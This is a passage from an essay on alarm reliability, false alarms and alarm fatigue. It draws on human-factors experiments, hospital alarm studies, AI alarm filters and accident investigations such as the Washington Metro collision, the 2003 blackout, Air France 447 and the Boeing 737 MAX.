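| Checks with a real fault | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% |

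The more reliable a plant becomes, the less reason its operators have to believe a warning.

Suppose operators receive 100 alarms a month, half of them true, and engineers add 50 monitors of this kind, each making one check a day. In 30 days the new monitors produce about 75 false warnings and 1.4 true ones, so the share of true alarms falls from 50% to 29%. If the share of alarms operators act on matches the share that are true, they deal with 25 of 50 real problems before the change and 15 of 51 after it.

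That calculation assumes that operators adjust their responses to the share of true alarms and can't tell the new alarms from the old ones. Experiments support the first assumption only under certain conditions, and designers can help operators tell the alarms apart.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

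Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students did mental arithmetic while supervising quality control at a simulated chemical plant. The alarm caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The groups differed only in the proportion of bad containers, so alarms were correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

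On average, students acted on almost all alarms when 70% or more were true, and on about 16% when 10% were true. But individual students differed widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was sensible in this experiment. The students could not tell true alarms from false ones, and the penalty was the same for responding to a false alarm as for ignoring a true one. When fewer than half the alarms were true, they therefore scored best by ignoring them all, which also left more time for the arithmetic.

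The second experiment contradicts the usual "cry wolf" account, in which false alarms teach people to stop responding. Another 80 students did the same job but could look at the raw data behind an alarm, which took about eight seconds. No student ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Even those whose alarms were 90% false checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. Students whose alarms were 90% true made the right decision on only 87%, because they often acted without checking. Because of the checking, students in the groups with less reliable alarms did about a fifth less arithmetic than those in the first experiment.

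Almost doubling the time needed for a check, to 14 seconds, changed little. But when students had a third task, those whose alarms were 90% false ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten.

False alarms therefore seem to cause neglect mainly when people cannot check them or are too busy to. A water works could show the latest laboratory sample beside each drift warning, and operators on a quiet shift would probably look at it. But these students met several alarms a minute for less than an hour, and Manzey and colleagues tested no system in which fewer than 10% of alarms were true. The monitor in the example has about a fifth of that rate, with one true warning in 54, and people may not keep checking it for years.

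### False alarms compared with misses

Designers can reduce a monitor's false alarms by moving its alarm limit, but the monitor will then miss more failures. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the effects of the two errors on 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

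The results include d′, a measure of how well people distinguish failures from normal operation, where higher is better.

| Alarm | Time to respond to failures (seconds) | Time to respond to true alarms (seconds) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

Students who got many false alarms did worse than students with no alarm, even though 56% of their alarms were true, a far higher share than for most workplace alarms. They still acted on 93% of true alarms but took four times as long as the group with the perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

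False alarms also affected the students between alarms. Their tracking was less accurate than that of the perfect-alarm group even before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge instead of trusting that no alarm meant no problem. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier tracked pilots' eye movements in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* and found a similar shift of attention towards the gauges. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. Their students relied on a green light whenever it was usually right, however many false alarms they had experienced, although the experiments were not designed to test this.

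Misses can still be harmful. The students with the miss-prone alarm noticed 95% of the failures it missed, but they had advantages that an operator who sees one real drift every few years does not. They knew the alarm missed a lot, failures came up in half the trials, and the gauge was in front of them.

### Alarm counts in hospitals

Hospitals have counted their alarms more thoroughly than most industries. Researchers there distinguish false alarms, in which the measurement is wrong, from non-actionable ones. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* explains that in a non-actionable alarm, the measurement is right but nobody needs to intervene.

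Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 77 beds produced 2.56 million alarms, including silent text messages. About 382,000 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes that ended too soon to need treatment.

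*Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (2023) counted a new monitor alarm every 88 seconds at each occupied bed, and staff acted on 5% of them. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, cites estimates that 72% to 99% of alarms are non-actionable or clinically irrelevant. Figures based on staff responses may understate how many alarms needed action, because a nurse who has stopped listening may also fail to act on those.

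Alarm fatigue is a loss of sensitivity to alarms caused by hearing too many of them. Drew and colleagues describe a patient's death, publicized in 2010, that followed several low heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Staff sometimes silence alarms at the central desk without checking the patient, or disable them permanently.

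Some of the excess alarms came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer's default for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, was a silent message, but the San Francisco hospital had changed it to a beep. It had done the same for several other conditions, including fast and slow heart rates. Each change probably seemed cautious, but persistent atrial fibrillation was one of the main sources of excess alarms.

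The monitors also stop checking for any abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones, if electrical noise from a loose electrode or a moving patient lasts long enough. A continuous tone signals this failure, which makes it conspicuous by design. But the tone sounds among 187 other audible alarms per bed per day, and the patient has no rhythm monitoring until somebody responds.

### Milford Haven

In a process plant, operators are most overloaded during an upset, when one disturbance pushes dozens of measurements past their limits and sets off more alarms than a person can read. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Most of the alarms may be true, so the base-rate calculation does not explain the overload.

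The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm had upset the plant that morning, and operators spent hours trying to stabilize it. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. An operator who needed only ten seconds to read an alarm, find its cause and decide what to do could have dealt with 66 of them in that time.

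*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. It also lists control-room displays that gave no overview of the process, and so many alarms that the operators responded less effectively. The operators therefore had hundreds of visible symptoms but no indication that the valve had failed. A clear message that the valve had not opened would have been more useful to them than most of the alarms.

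Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An operator who cannot tell what is wrong has trouble judging whether a shutdown is necessary, which is a reason to leave that decision to an automatic trip.

### Grading, delaying and removing alarms

One remedy is to show how likely each alarm is to be true. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested this "likelihood alarm" on 60 people in the simulated chemical plant. One version gave 68 identical red alarms for every 100 containers. The other gave the same number of alerts but split them into 16 red alarms, 14 of which were true, and 52 amber warnings that a container might be faulty.

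Without access to the raw data, people acted on about two-thirds of the plain alarms. With graded alarms, they acted on 99% of the red ones and 31% of the amber ones, made fewer wrong decisions and did more arithmetic. When people could check the raw data, grading no longer reduced errors, but it still left more time for the arithmetic because they checked only 37% of the red alarms.

Grading warnings moves the cry-wolf effect into the amber tier. Early evidence of drift is weak, so an early warning would be amber, and people in the experiment ignored about 70% of amber warnings. An operator might then ignore the warning on day 5 and respond only when it turned red. Amber warnings of slow faults probably need to go to someone whose job is to investigate them, rather than to the operator.

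A second remedy is to delay alarms. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have suppressed those, but it would also have delayed every alarm about a baby who needed help.

Delaying a warning works much better for slow faults. Suppose the monitor in the opening example warns only after flagging several checks in a row, and its errors are independent from one check to the next.

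| Flags in a row before a warning | Real faults caught at the first opportunity | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 90% | 27% |
| 3 | 86% | 87% |

With daily checks, waiting for three flags delays the warning by two days. In that time the chlorine at the water works falls by only another 0.04 mg/L, which is worth accepting for a warning that staff can believe. A fault that persists also gets more chances to trigger the warning. But if the false flags have a lasting cause, such as a week of muddy river water, they will come on consecutive days and the delay will remove few of them.

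Grouping addresses repeated alarms and alarm floods. Drew and colleagues propose that a monitor announce atrial fibrillation when it starts and when it stops, instead of sounding throughout. They also suggest adjustable delays for some other alarms. They based these proposals on alarm counts and did not measure whether nurses would respond better.

Removing only a few of the alarms that need no action achieves little. If staff need to act on 5% of alarms, removing half of the rest raises the share to only 9.5%. Removing 90% of the rest raises it to 34%, which is still low enough for some of Manzey's students to ignore every alarm.

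Making a monitor less sensitive can even reduce the number of faults that go unhandled. If a sensitive monitor catches 95% of faults but staff act on only 30% of its warnings, they deal with 28.5% of faults. If a less sensitive monitor catches 70% and staff act on 90% of its warnings, they deal with 63%. Designers are reluctant to make this change because people can blame the monitor for a fault it missed, while an ignored warning looks like the operator's mistake.

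Sending slow faults to maintenance keeps them from competing for operators' attention. A drift warning that allows three weeks for recalibration does not need to sound in the control room. But where a warning goes should depend on how much time there is to respond, not on what kind of part failed. Technical alarms made up 31% of the San Francisco total, and many of them concerned equipment problems such as loose electrodes, but the technical alarm that signals a loss of rhythm detection needs someone at the bedside right away.

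This remedy rests mostly on reasoning, and a maintenance team that gets 75 false warnings a month may stop reading them too. But the team at least has time to check each warning, and checking kept the students in the second experiment from ignoring their alarms.

### Filtering alarms with AI

Software could also decide which alarms people hear. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020) describes an algorithm that identifies false intensive-care alarms from their context. Much of the necessary evidence is already in the monitor. A filter could apply the rule Drew's nurse scientists used for stopped-heart alarms, which they judged false if another sensor still showed a pulse or if any of the seven electrical signals showed a heartbeat.

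More recent work uses AI to predict emergencies. These predictions create new alarms, and some studies limit their number in advance. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) matches its model's alarm burden to that of each competing score, then compares how many of the observations before a cardiac arrest each one flags. The comparison counts at most one alarm per patient every eight hours, so a device that repeated its alerts would produce more alarms than this count. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) recommends that clinical staff agree on an alert budget before anyone trains a model. In its example, a 20-bed unit calculates 120 scores a day. If staff will accept two alerts a day, the model may flag at most 1.7% of scores.

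Filtering out false alarms creates a new silent failure, because the filter can also remove true alarms. Suppose 888 of 1,000 heart-rhythm alarms are false, as in San Francisco, and a filter removes 90% of the false alarms and 2% of the true ones. Nurses then hear about 199 alarms, of which 55% are true, up from 11%, but nobody on the ward knows that about two true alarms were removed.

The filter can also drift. If the hospital changes its electrodes and the filter starts removing 20% of true alarms, the ward becomes slightly quieter, which staff could mistake for an improvement. They can check for this by reviewing a random sample of suppressed alarms, but the sample may need to be large. When the filter is working well, only 0.28% of suppressed alarms are true, so a reviewer would have to examine more than 1,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. After the filter has deteriorated, the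 share is 2.7% and about 110 are enough. A monthly review of a few hundred would therefore catch a serious decline but could not confirm that the filter still worked as well as it did at first.

The filter would be safer if it lowered an alarm's priority instead of deleting the alarm. Nurses could still see the suppressed alarms on a screen, and a second sensor that detected no pulse could override the filter.

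### Needless stops and bypassed protection

Automatic protection avoids alarm fatigue because it doesn't depend on an operator believing an alarm. Manzey and colleagues argue that where operators cannot check an alarm and most alarms are true, designers might as well automate the response, since people comply with nearly every alarm anyway. Where most alarms are false but missing a real one would be disastrous, they recommend requiring operators to respond every time, as airline pilots must for collision-avoidance alerts.

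The base rate still determines how often the action is needless. If a share p of warnings is true, acting on every warning is worthwhile only when an unhandled fault does more than (1 − p)/p times as much harm as a needless action. For p = 1.9%, that is about 53 times as much. Taking an extra water sample easily meets that standard, but shutting off a town's water may not. Some needless actions are also dangerous in themselves, as when a car brakes hard in front of a lorry.

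If the monitor in the opening example could shut down the water works and ran one check a day, it would cause about 18 needless shutdowns a year and a justified one about every three years. Combining several monitors changes the rates of both false alarms and missed faults.

| Arrangement | Needless trips per year | Faults missed on a single check |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 18 | 5% |
| Two monitors, either can trip | 36 | 0.25% |
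| Two monitors, both must agree | 0.9 | 9.8% |
| Three monitors, any two must agree | 2.6 | 0.7% |

Three monitors that issue a warning only when at least two agree produce fewer false alarms and miss fewer failures than a single monitor. This assumes that their errors are independent, but monitors trained on the same data would often be wrong at the same time.

Frequent needless trips also tempt staff to switch the protection off. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites research in which nurses with 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day ignored them or turned them off inappropriately. A needless trip disrupts work far more than a needless alarm, so staff are presumably more tempted to bypass it. The hospital research doesn't show how often staff bypass trips.

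Even a short bypass can undo all the benefit of better hardware and self-tests. The trip that revealed 90% of its failures had an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0045, equivalent to 1.6 days a year without protection. If staff bypass it for two days a year, the risk more than doubles. A bypassed trip is also a latent failure, so the control room should display every bypass for as long as it lasts, and the bypass should expire at the end of the shift unless someone renews it.

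## Accident investigations of hidden and visible failures

Official accident reports reconstruct what failed, what the automation did and what the operators could see, often to the second. Unlike simulator studies, they cover trained staff who were doing their normal jobs and did not expect a failure.

### The Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009, a Metro train in Washington, D.C., ran into the back of a stopped train, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. Engineers had built the train control system to fail safe, but it had stopped detecting the train that was hit, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

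The system divides the track into blocks. A transmitter at one end of each block sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. While the signal arrives, it holds up a relay, which indicates that the block is empty. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops and the system treats the block as occupied. A dead transmitter or a cut wire would also drop the relay and stop any train approaching from behind because, as with the railway semaphore, something must sustain the condition that lets trains proceed.

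In Washington, an amplifier in the transmitter's electronics was producing an unwanted oscillation, which travelled through the metal equipment racks to the receiver and closely resembled the real signal. On 17 June, technicians adjusting the circuit after replacing a trackside part raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. This made the oscillation strong enough to hold the relay up even with a train in the block. For the next five days, the circuit detected almost none of the trains that passed.

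The fault did no damage at first because trains kept moving. An undetected train receives no speed commands and starts to brake, but most trains presumably had enough momentum to reach the next block, where the system detected them again. Train 214 stopped entirely inside the faulty block. Its operator had been driving by hand at about 25 miles per hour, although the system would have allowed 45. The operator saw the authorized speed drop to zero and attributed this to the train ahead, which was standing at the next station.

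The following train had also stopped automatically. After 39 seconds, its authorized speed went from zero back to 55 miles per hour, and it accelerated. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train ahead from the following train's operator. She applied the emergency brake once she could see it, but too late, and the trains collided about 48 seconds after the authorized speed returned to 55.

The control centre received about 8,000 alarms a week for faulty track circuits, or one every 76 seconds. Roughly 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits produced most of them. The transit authority had classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted each one after 60 seconds if nobody acknowledged it. The software also created and removed more than 1,000 non-existent trains a week. To limit this nuisance, it erased any train that went undetected for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. The NTSB concluded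 that nobody could have expected the controllers to foresee the collision.

Train operators had not reported the circuit either. According to the findings reproduced in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, the system slowed trains to keep them apart, so one more slowdown did not seem unusual to operators.

In 2005, trains had nearly collided twice near another station because a circuit failed to detect them. Archived data showed that this circuit had been faulty since at least 1988. The transit authority responded with a more thorough test, which offered the best chance of finding the later fault, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed in 2009 had heard of it. If crews had used the test after the work on 17 June, they would have discovered that the circuit they had worked on was failing to detect trains.

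The NTSB recommended replacing the electronics, testing them regularly and using software to detect in real time when the system lost track of a train. It also supported the transit authority's plan to reduce false alarms as part of that work. When technicians tested the rest of the system, they found the oscillation in the transmitters of 208 circuits. It had also reached the receiver in 82 of those circuits, and eight needed correction.

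The accident shows a limit of fail-safe design. The track circuit was safe against any failure that removed the signal, but not against one that imitated it. The part of the system that set speeds used only the current readings and kept no record of earlier ones. A simple comparison of each reading with the one before it could have exposed the fault when the first train went missing, because a train cannot disappear between one block and the next. The same check is nearly useless against slow drift.

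### The 2003 blackout

Six years before the Washington case, where alarms were too common to be useful, a control room in Ohio lost its alarms altogether. The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and spread across eight American states and part of Canada. FirstEnergy's control room relied on a program that, according to IT World Canada, gave operators visual and audible indications of events on their part of the grid. A programming fault caused the program to stall soon after 2:14 p.m.

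The screens did not show that the alarm program had stalled, so it looked as if there were no alarms to report. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines short-circuited against trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* reports that employees did not know their line-monitoring software had failed. Just before 4:06 p.m., the grid lost another major line, Sammis-Star, and the failures began to cascade.

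The operators therefore had almost two hours to act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, deliberately cutting off some customers to protect the rest. No operator would do that without good evidence that the grid was in trouble, and the software meant to supply that evidence was not running.

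Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. One answer is a heartbeat, a signal that the alarm program must send every few seconds. If the signal stops, a separate alarm goes off. This applies the fail-safe principle to the alarm itself, and would have exposed the stalled program within a minute. The Washington accident suggests that the heartbeat should come from the part of the program that processes alarms, since a computer can keep sending heartbeats after that part has stopped.

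The software failure was only part of the problem. The interim investigation found that it "may have contributed significantly" to the blackout. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) recounts that the final report placed most of the blame on FirstEnergy for poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the organization responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and looks instead for the decisions and omissions behind each event. The official investigators' first recommendation, of 46, was to make the industry's voluntary reliability rules mandatory. A working alarm would have given FirstEnergy's staff a much better chance to respond, but they might still have failed to do so because they were poorly trained.

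### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. Its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had been reading −8 feet while the aircraft was far higher. The altimeter did not flag the reading as an error, so the autothrottle, which controls engine power, used it. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that the autothrottle switched to a mode meant for the last 27 feet of a landing and cut the engines to idle. The autopilot, which was using the working right-hand altimeter, continued to fly the approach.

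The fault stayed hidden at first because the pilots wanted idle power. Air traffic control had brought them in above the normal descent path, so they needed to lose height and speed together. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, found that for 70 seconds the automation did exactly what the crew would have expected. The speed then fell below the selected 144 knots, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on the descent path. This again masked the fault, because the increased angle of the wings made up for the lost speed until they could no longer provide enough lift.

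The crew had noticed the altimeter fault. The landing gear warning horn sounded for about a minute and a half at around 8,000 feet, where it made no sense, and the captain, whose display showed the false height, remarked "Radio Altimeter". But the crew had good reason to think they had isolated the fault, because they were using the right-hand autopilot, which had its own altimeter, and Boeing's manuals and training gave them no way of knowing that the autothrottle always took its height from the left one.

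The pilots knew which instrument was wrong but not which other equipment depended on it, which is a different problem from a failure that nobody notices. An ordinary "altimeter failed" message might have added little, but a warning that the autothrottle was using the bad reading would have given them the information they lacked.

The cockpit display showed the autothrottle's mode, but it used the word "RETARD" both for an ordinary descent and for the final moments of a landing. The clues were that the word stayed on the screen and the aircraft kept slowing. Dekker calls these non-events and argues that people are bad at noticing them, especially when the automation has started by doing what they wanted. The crew worked through their landing checklist for about 30 seconds while the speed fell below the selected value. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to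 flash, but they did not respond to that either.

At 460 feet the control column shook to warn of an approaching stall. The first officer correctly pushed the throttles forward at once, but the captain took control, probably interrupting him. The autothrottle, which had earlier hidden the problem, then pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the throttles were fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet left.

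The Dutch Safety Board and Dekker disagreed about the crew. The Board said that the pilots should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because they had not finished preparing to land, and that they had failed to monitor their speed. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed. He also objected to the manufacturer's advice after the accident, which he summarized as telling crews to mistrust the machine and stare harder at it. He wrote that this advice ignored decades of research and left a single failure able to cause the same accident.

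Dekker's objection to the advice is convincing, but the Board's recommendations went well beyond that advice. The Board wanted Boeing to make the altimeter more reliable, and regulators to have the autothrottle's response to false heights corrected. It also asked regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning and to require one if it proved effective. Such a warning has an advantage over messages about individual faults because it would sound whether the cause was an altimeter, an engine or a distracted pilot.

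Boeing did not write an in-flight checklist for this fault. The company said that a checklist has to start from a failure that the crew can readily identify from an alert, and this failure produced no alert.

### Comair 3272

Of these accidents, the one most like the drifting estimator happened on 9 January 1997, when a Comair turboprop crashed while approaching Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. Thin, rough ice had been building up on the wings while the autopilot was flying. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter to NASA, gives a detailed timeline.

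| Time relative to the autopilot disconnecting | Event |
|---|---|
| 4½ to 5 minutes before | Ice begins to reduce the aircraft's performance |
| 14 seconds before | The left bank passes 20 degrees, and the autopilot turns the control wheel right to resist it |
| 9 seconds before | Speed starts to drop below 150 knots, and the pilots begin adding power |
| 3 seconds before | The captain points out the low speed |
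| 0 | The bank exceeds 45 degrees and the autopilot disconnects |
| About 1 second after | The stall warning starts |

For 14 seconds the wheel turned one way while the aircraft rolled the other. When the autopilot disengaged, the roll accelerated sharply. The pilots applied opposite control within one second, but the aircraft rolled past 140 degrees and pitched steeply towards the ground. The moving wheel was in plain sight, as in Norman's fuel-leak example, but unlike Norman's crew, these pilots had very little time to notice it.

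The disconnection was conspicuous, but it came too late. The autopilot had stayed engaged until a pilot could no longer correct the roll gently, and the aircraft was already out of control when the crew took over. A signal when the wheel and the roll first moved in opposite directions would have come up to 14 seconds earlier. A signal about the ice or the lost performance could have come minutes earlier, when flying faster would probably have been enough.

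The ice would have been hard to see. When NASA reproduced the conditions in an icing tunnel for the NTSB, a rough, partly transparent layer formed that was no more than a quarter of an inch thick, and observers at the tunnel window often had trouble seeing the ice. In many of the tests, half-inch ridges also grew along the seams of the de-icing boots, which are made of rubber and inflate to break ice off the wings. Comair had told its pilots to wait for thicker ice before inflating the boots, for fear that a shell of ice would form around them once inflated. Yet the thin, rough ice could disturb the airflow more than the three-inch ice shapes that engineers used in certification tests.

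The stall warning had a related weakness. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a review of the accident, says that the system made no allowance for ice, whereas some other aircraft warned at a higher speed once the crew had switched on ice protection. An iced wing stalls at a higher speed, so a threshold set for a clean wing leaves less time to react. A monitor of a learned component has the same problem when engineers set its limits in one environment and use it in another.

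The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) identifies the probable cause as the FAA's failure to set adequate standards for flight in icing conditions, ensure that airlines adopted an approved de-icing procedure, and require adequate minimum speeds. It lists the crew's decision to fly slowly in icing conditions with the flaps retracted as a contributing factor. Nine months before the accident, the manufacturer had changed its advice and told pilots to use the de-icing boots at the first sign of ice, but only two of the seven U.S. airlines flying the aircraft type had adopted the change.

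The NTSB recommended that crews of modern turboprops turn on the de-icing boots as soon as they enter icing conditions. Comair's manual defined those as visible moisture, such as cloud or snow, at 5°C or below. This let pilots decide by checking the thermometer and looking out of the window, rather than by judging ice they might not be able to see. When a hidden fault is hard to detect but precautions have few drawbacks, acting on the conditions that cause it may work better than trying to make it visible.

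De-icing boots did not guarantee safety, because they typically leave about 20% of the ice behind, and wind-tunnel tests showed that rough ice covering only 5% to 10% of the boot area could significantly reduce performance. The NTSB therefore also asked for better ice detection and protection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. A false reading from one sensor had triggered MCAS, an automatic function that pushes the nose down when the wings seem to meet the air at too steep an angle. Indonesian investigators found that the pilots had never been told how to respond quickly when the automated system malfunctioned (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

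The effects were obvious to the pilots because the nose kept going down, but the system responsible, MCAS, was hidden from them. According to investigators quoted in The Independent, the absence of MCAS from the manuals and training "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems". Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the symptoms and respond correctly without knowing the cause. World of Aviation reports that the investigators found this assumption followed industry guidelines but proved wrong.

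The aircraft had a second sensor for the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an AOA DISAGREE alert should have appeared when the two sensors differed. The investigators found that Boeing had not enabled the alert correctly during development. Boeing had intended it to be standard, but the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional AOA display, which most airlines had not bought. The missing alert was itself a latent failure, because airlines that had never seen it had no reason to notice its absence.

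The alert might not have saved flight 610, because it would have shown the pilots that two sensors disagreed, but not that an undisclosed system was acting on one of them or how to stop it. There is a stronger case that the alert would have helped maintenance. The sensor had malfunctioned on the same aircraft the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew resolve the problem. The airline then kept the aircraft in service. If the alert had appeared on that earlier flight, the crew could have reported it, and mechanics would have had a good reason to check the sensor on the ground, without the pressure of an in-flight emergency.

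The second MAX accident happened even though Boeing had already told airlines about the fault and how to respond. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The main changes to MCAS were therefore to how it behaves. Boeing says that it now acts only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never pushes so hard that the pilots can't override it with the control column.

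According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators also recommended activating the disagreement alert and considering how multiple alerts affect a crew. On the original aircraft, pilots would have had to interpret the disagreement alert while struggling to stay in the air. With MCAS changed, the alert can warn them of a fault whose worst consequences the design already prevents.

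### Air France 447

Of these cases, the loss of Air France flight 447 is the strongest evidence that automation needs to do more than fail obviously. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. Warnings accompanied the disconnection of the autopilot and automatic thrust, and the pilots knew immediately that they had to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

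The BEA, the French investigation bureau, found in its 2012 final report that the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, which made the aircraft climb, lose speed and stall. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The speed readings had become valid again within about a minute of the disconnection, yet the crew never recognized that the aircraft had stalled.

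The crew received an alert that the automation was giving up control, but no explanation of the fault. The messages on their screens listed the lost functions, and none clearly indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. A pilot relying on that warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

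The BEA's recommendations included more practice in flying by hand at high altitude, a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds, and an evaluation of whether cockpits should show the angle of attack directly. An angle-of-attack display would probably have helped more than another alarm, but it is hard to say how much, because the crew already had instruments showing that the nose was high and the aircraft was descending fast.

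The aircraft's redundancy also failed in the way the formula for common-cause failures predicts, because the same ice affected all three sets of speed probes together. *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2013) includes both this accident and the 2003 blackout as examples of common-cause failure.

### A shutdown that exposed tampering

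In August 2017, by contrast, a fail-safe response at a Saudi petrochemical plant revealed an intrusion that no operator had seen. The plant's safety system shut down part of the process, and investigators brought in by the owner found that intruders had tampered with the safety controllers. Some of the controllers had detected an inconsistency in their own software and moved the plant to its safe state. There is no public accident report, so this account relies on what security companies and journalists have published.

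The plant had stopped and the owner wanted to know why, so nobody had to believe a warning. If a backup controller had taken over smoothly, the owner would have had less reason to investigate, and the tampering might have continued.

But the plant had reportedly shut down earlier, in June, and staff treated that shutdown as an equipment fault. They could see that the plant had stopped, but not why. A shutdown can lead to an investigation only if someone treats it as unexplained until they find the cause.

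### How the cases compare

The last column of this table is a judgement about what would probably have happened, which no investigation can confirm.

| Case | Sudden or gradual | Hidden or masked | Safe action available | Time to act | Would a clearer signal have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Metro | Sudden | Hidden; trains coasted through the faulty block | Stop the trains | Five days, then under a minute | Very likely, if it reached maintenance staff early |
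| 2003 blackout | Sudden | Hidden; a stalled alarm looked like a quiet one | Disconnect part of the Cleveland area | Almost two hours | Probably, with trained staff |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Sudden fault, gradual loss of speed | Masked by the approach, then by the autopilot | Add power and climb away | About 100 seconds | Probably, as an early low-speed warning |
| Comair 3272 | Gradual, then sudden | Masked by the autopilot | Fly faster and remove the ice | About 5 minutes, then 14 seconds | Probably, if it came before the roll |
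| Lion Air 610 | Sudden and repeated | Effects visible, cause hidden | Switch off the automatic trim | Minutes | Uncertain in flight; likely for maintenance the day before |
| Air France 447 | Sudden | Disconnection visible, cause unclear | Hold a known pitch and power | A minute or so before the stall | Uncertain; a better explanation might have |
| Saudi plant | Hidden tampering, sudden trip | Hidden until the trip | Shut down | None needed | The shutdown was the signal |

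Extra warning looks most useful where people had time to act and knew of a safe action. In Washington, technicians with test equipment could have used a warning during the five days before the collision. A warning to the operator of the second train would have had to arrive within the 48 seconds before impact.

The crews of Air France 447 and Lion Air 610 had plenty of warnings but lacked an explanation that connected the warnings to a cause and an action. Another alert of the same kind could easily have made things worse.

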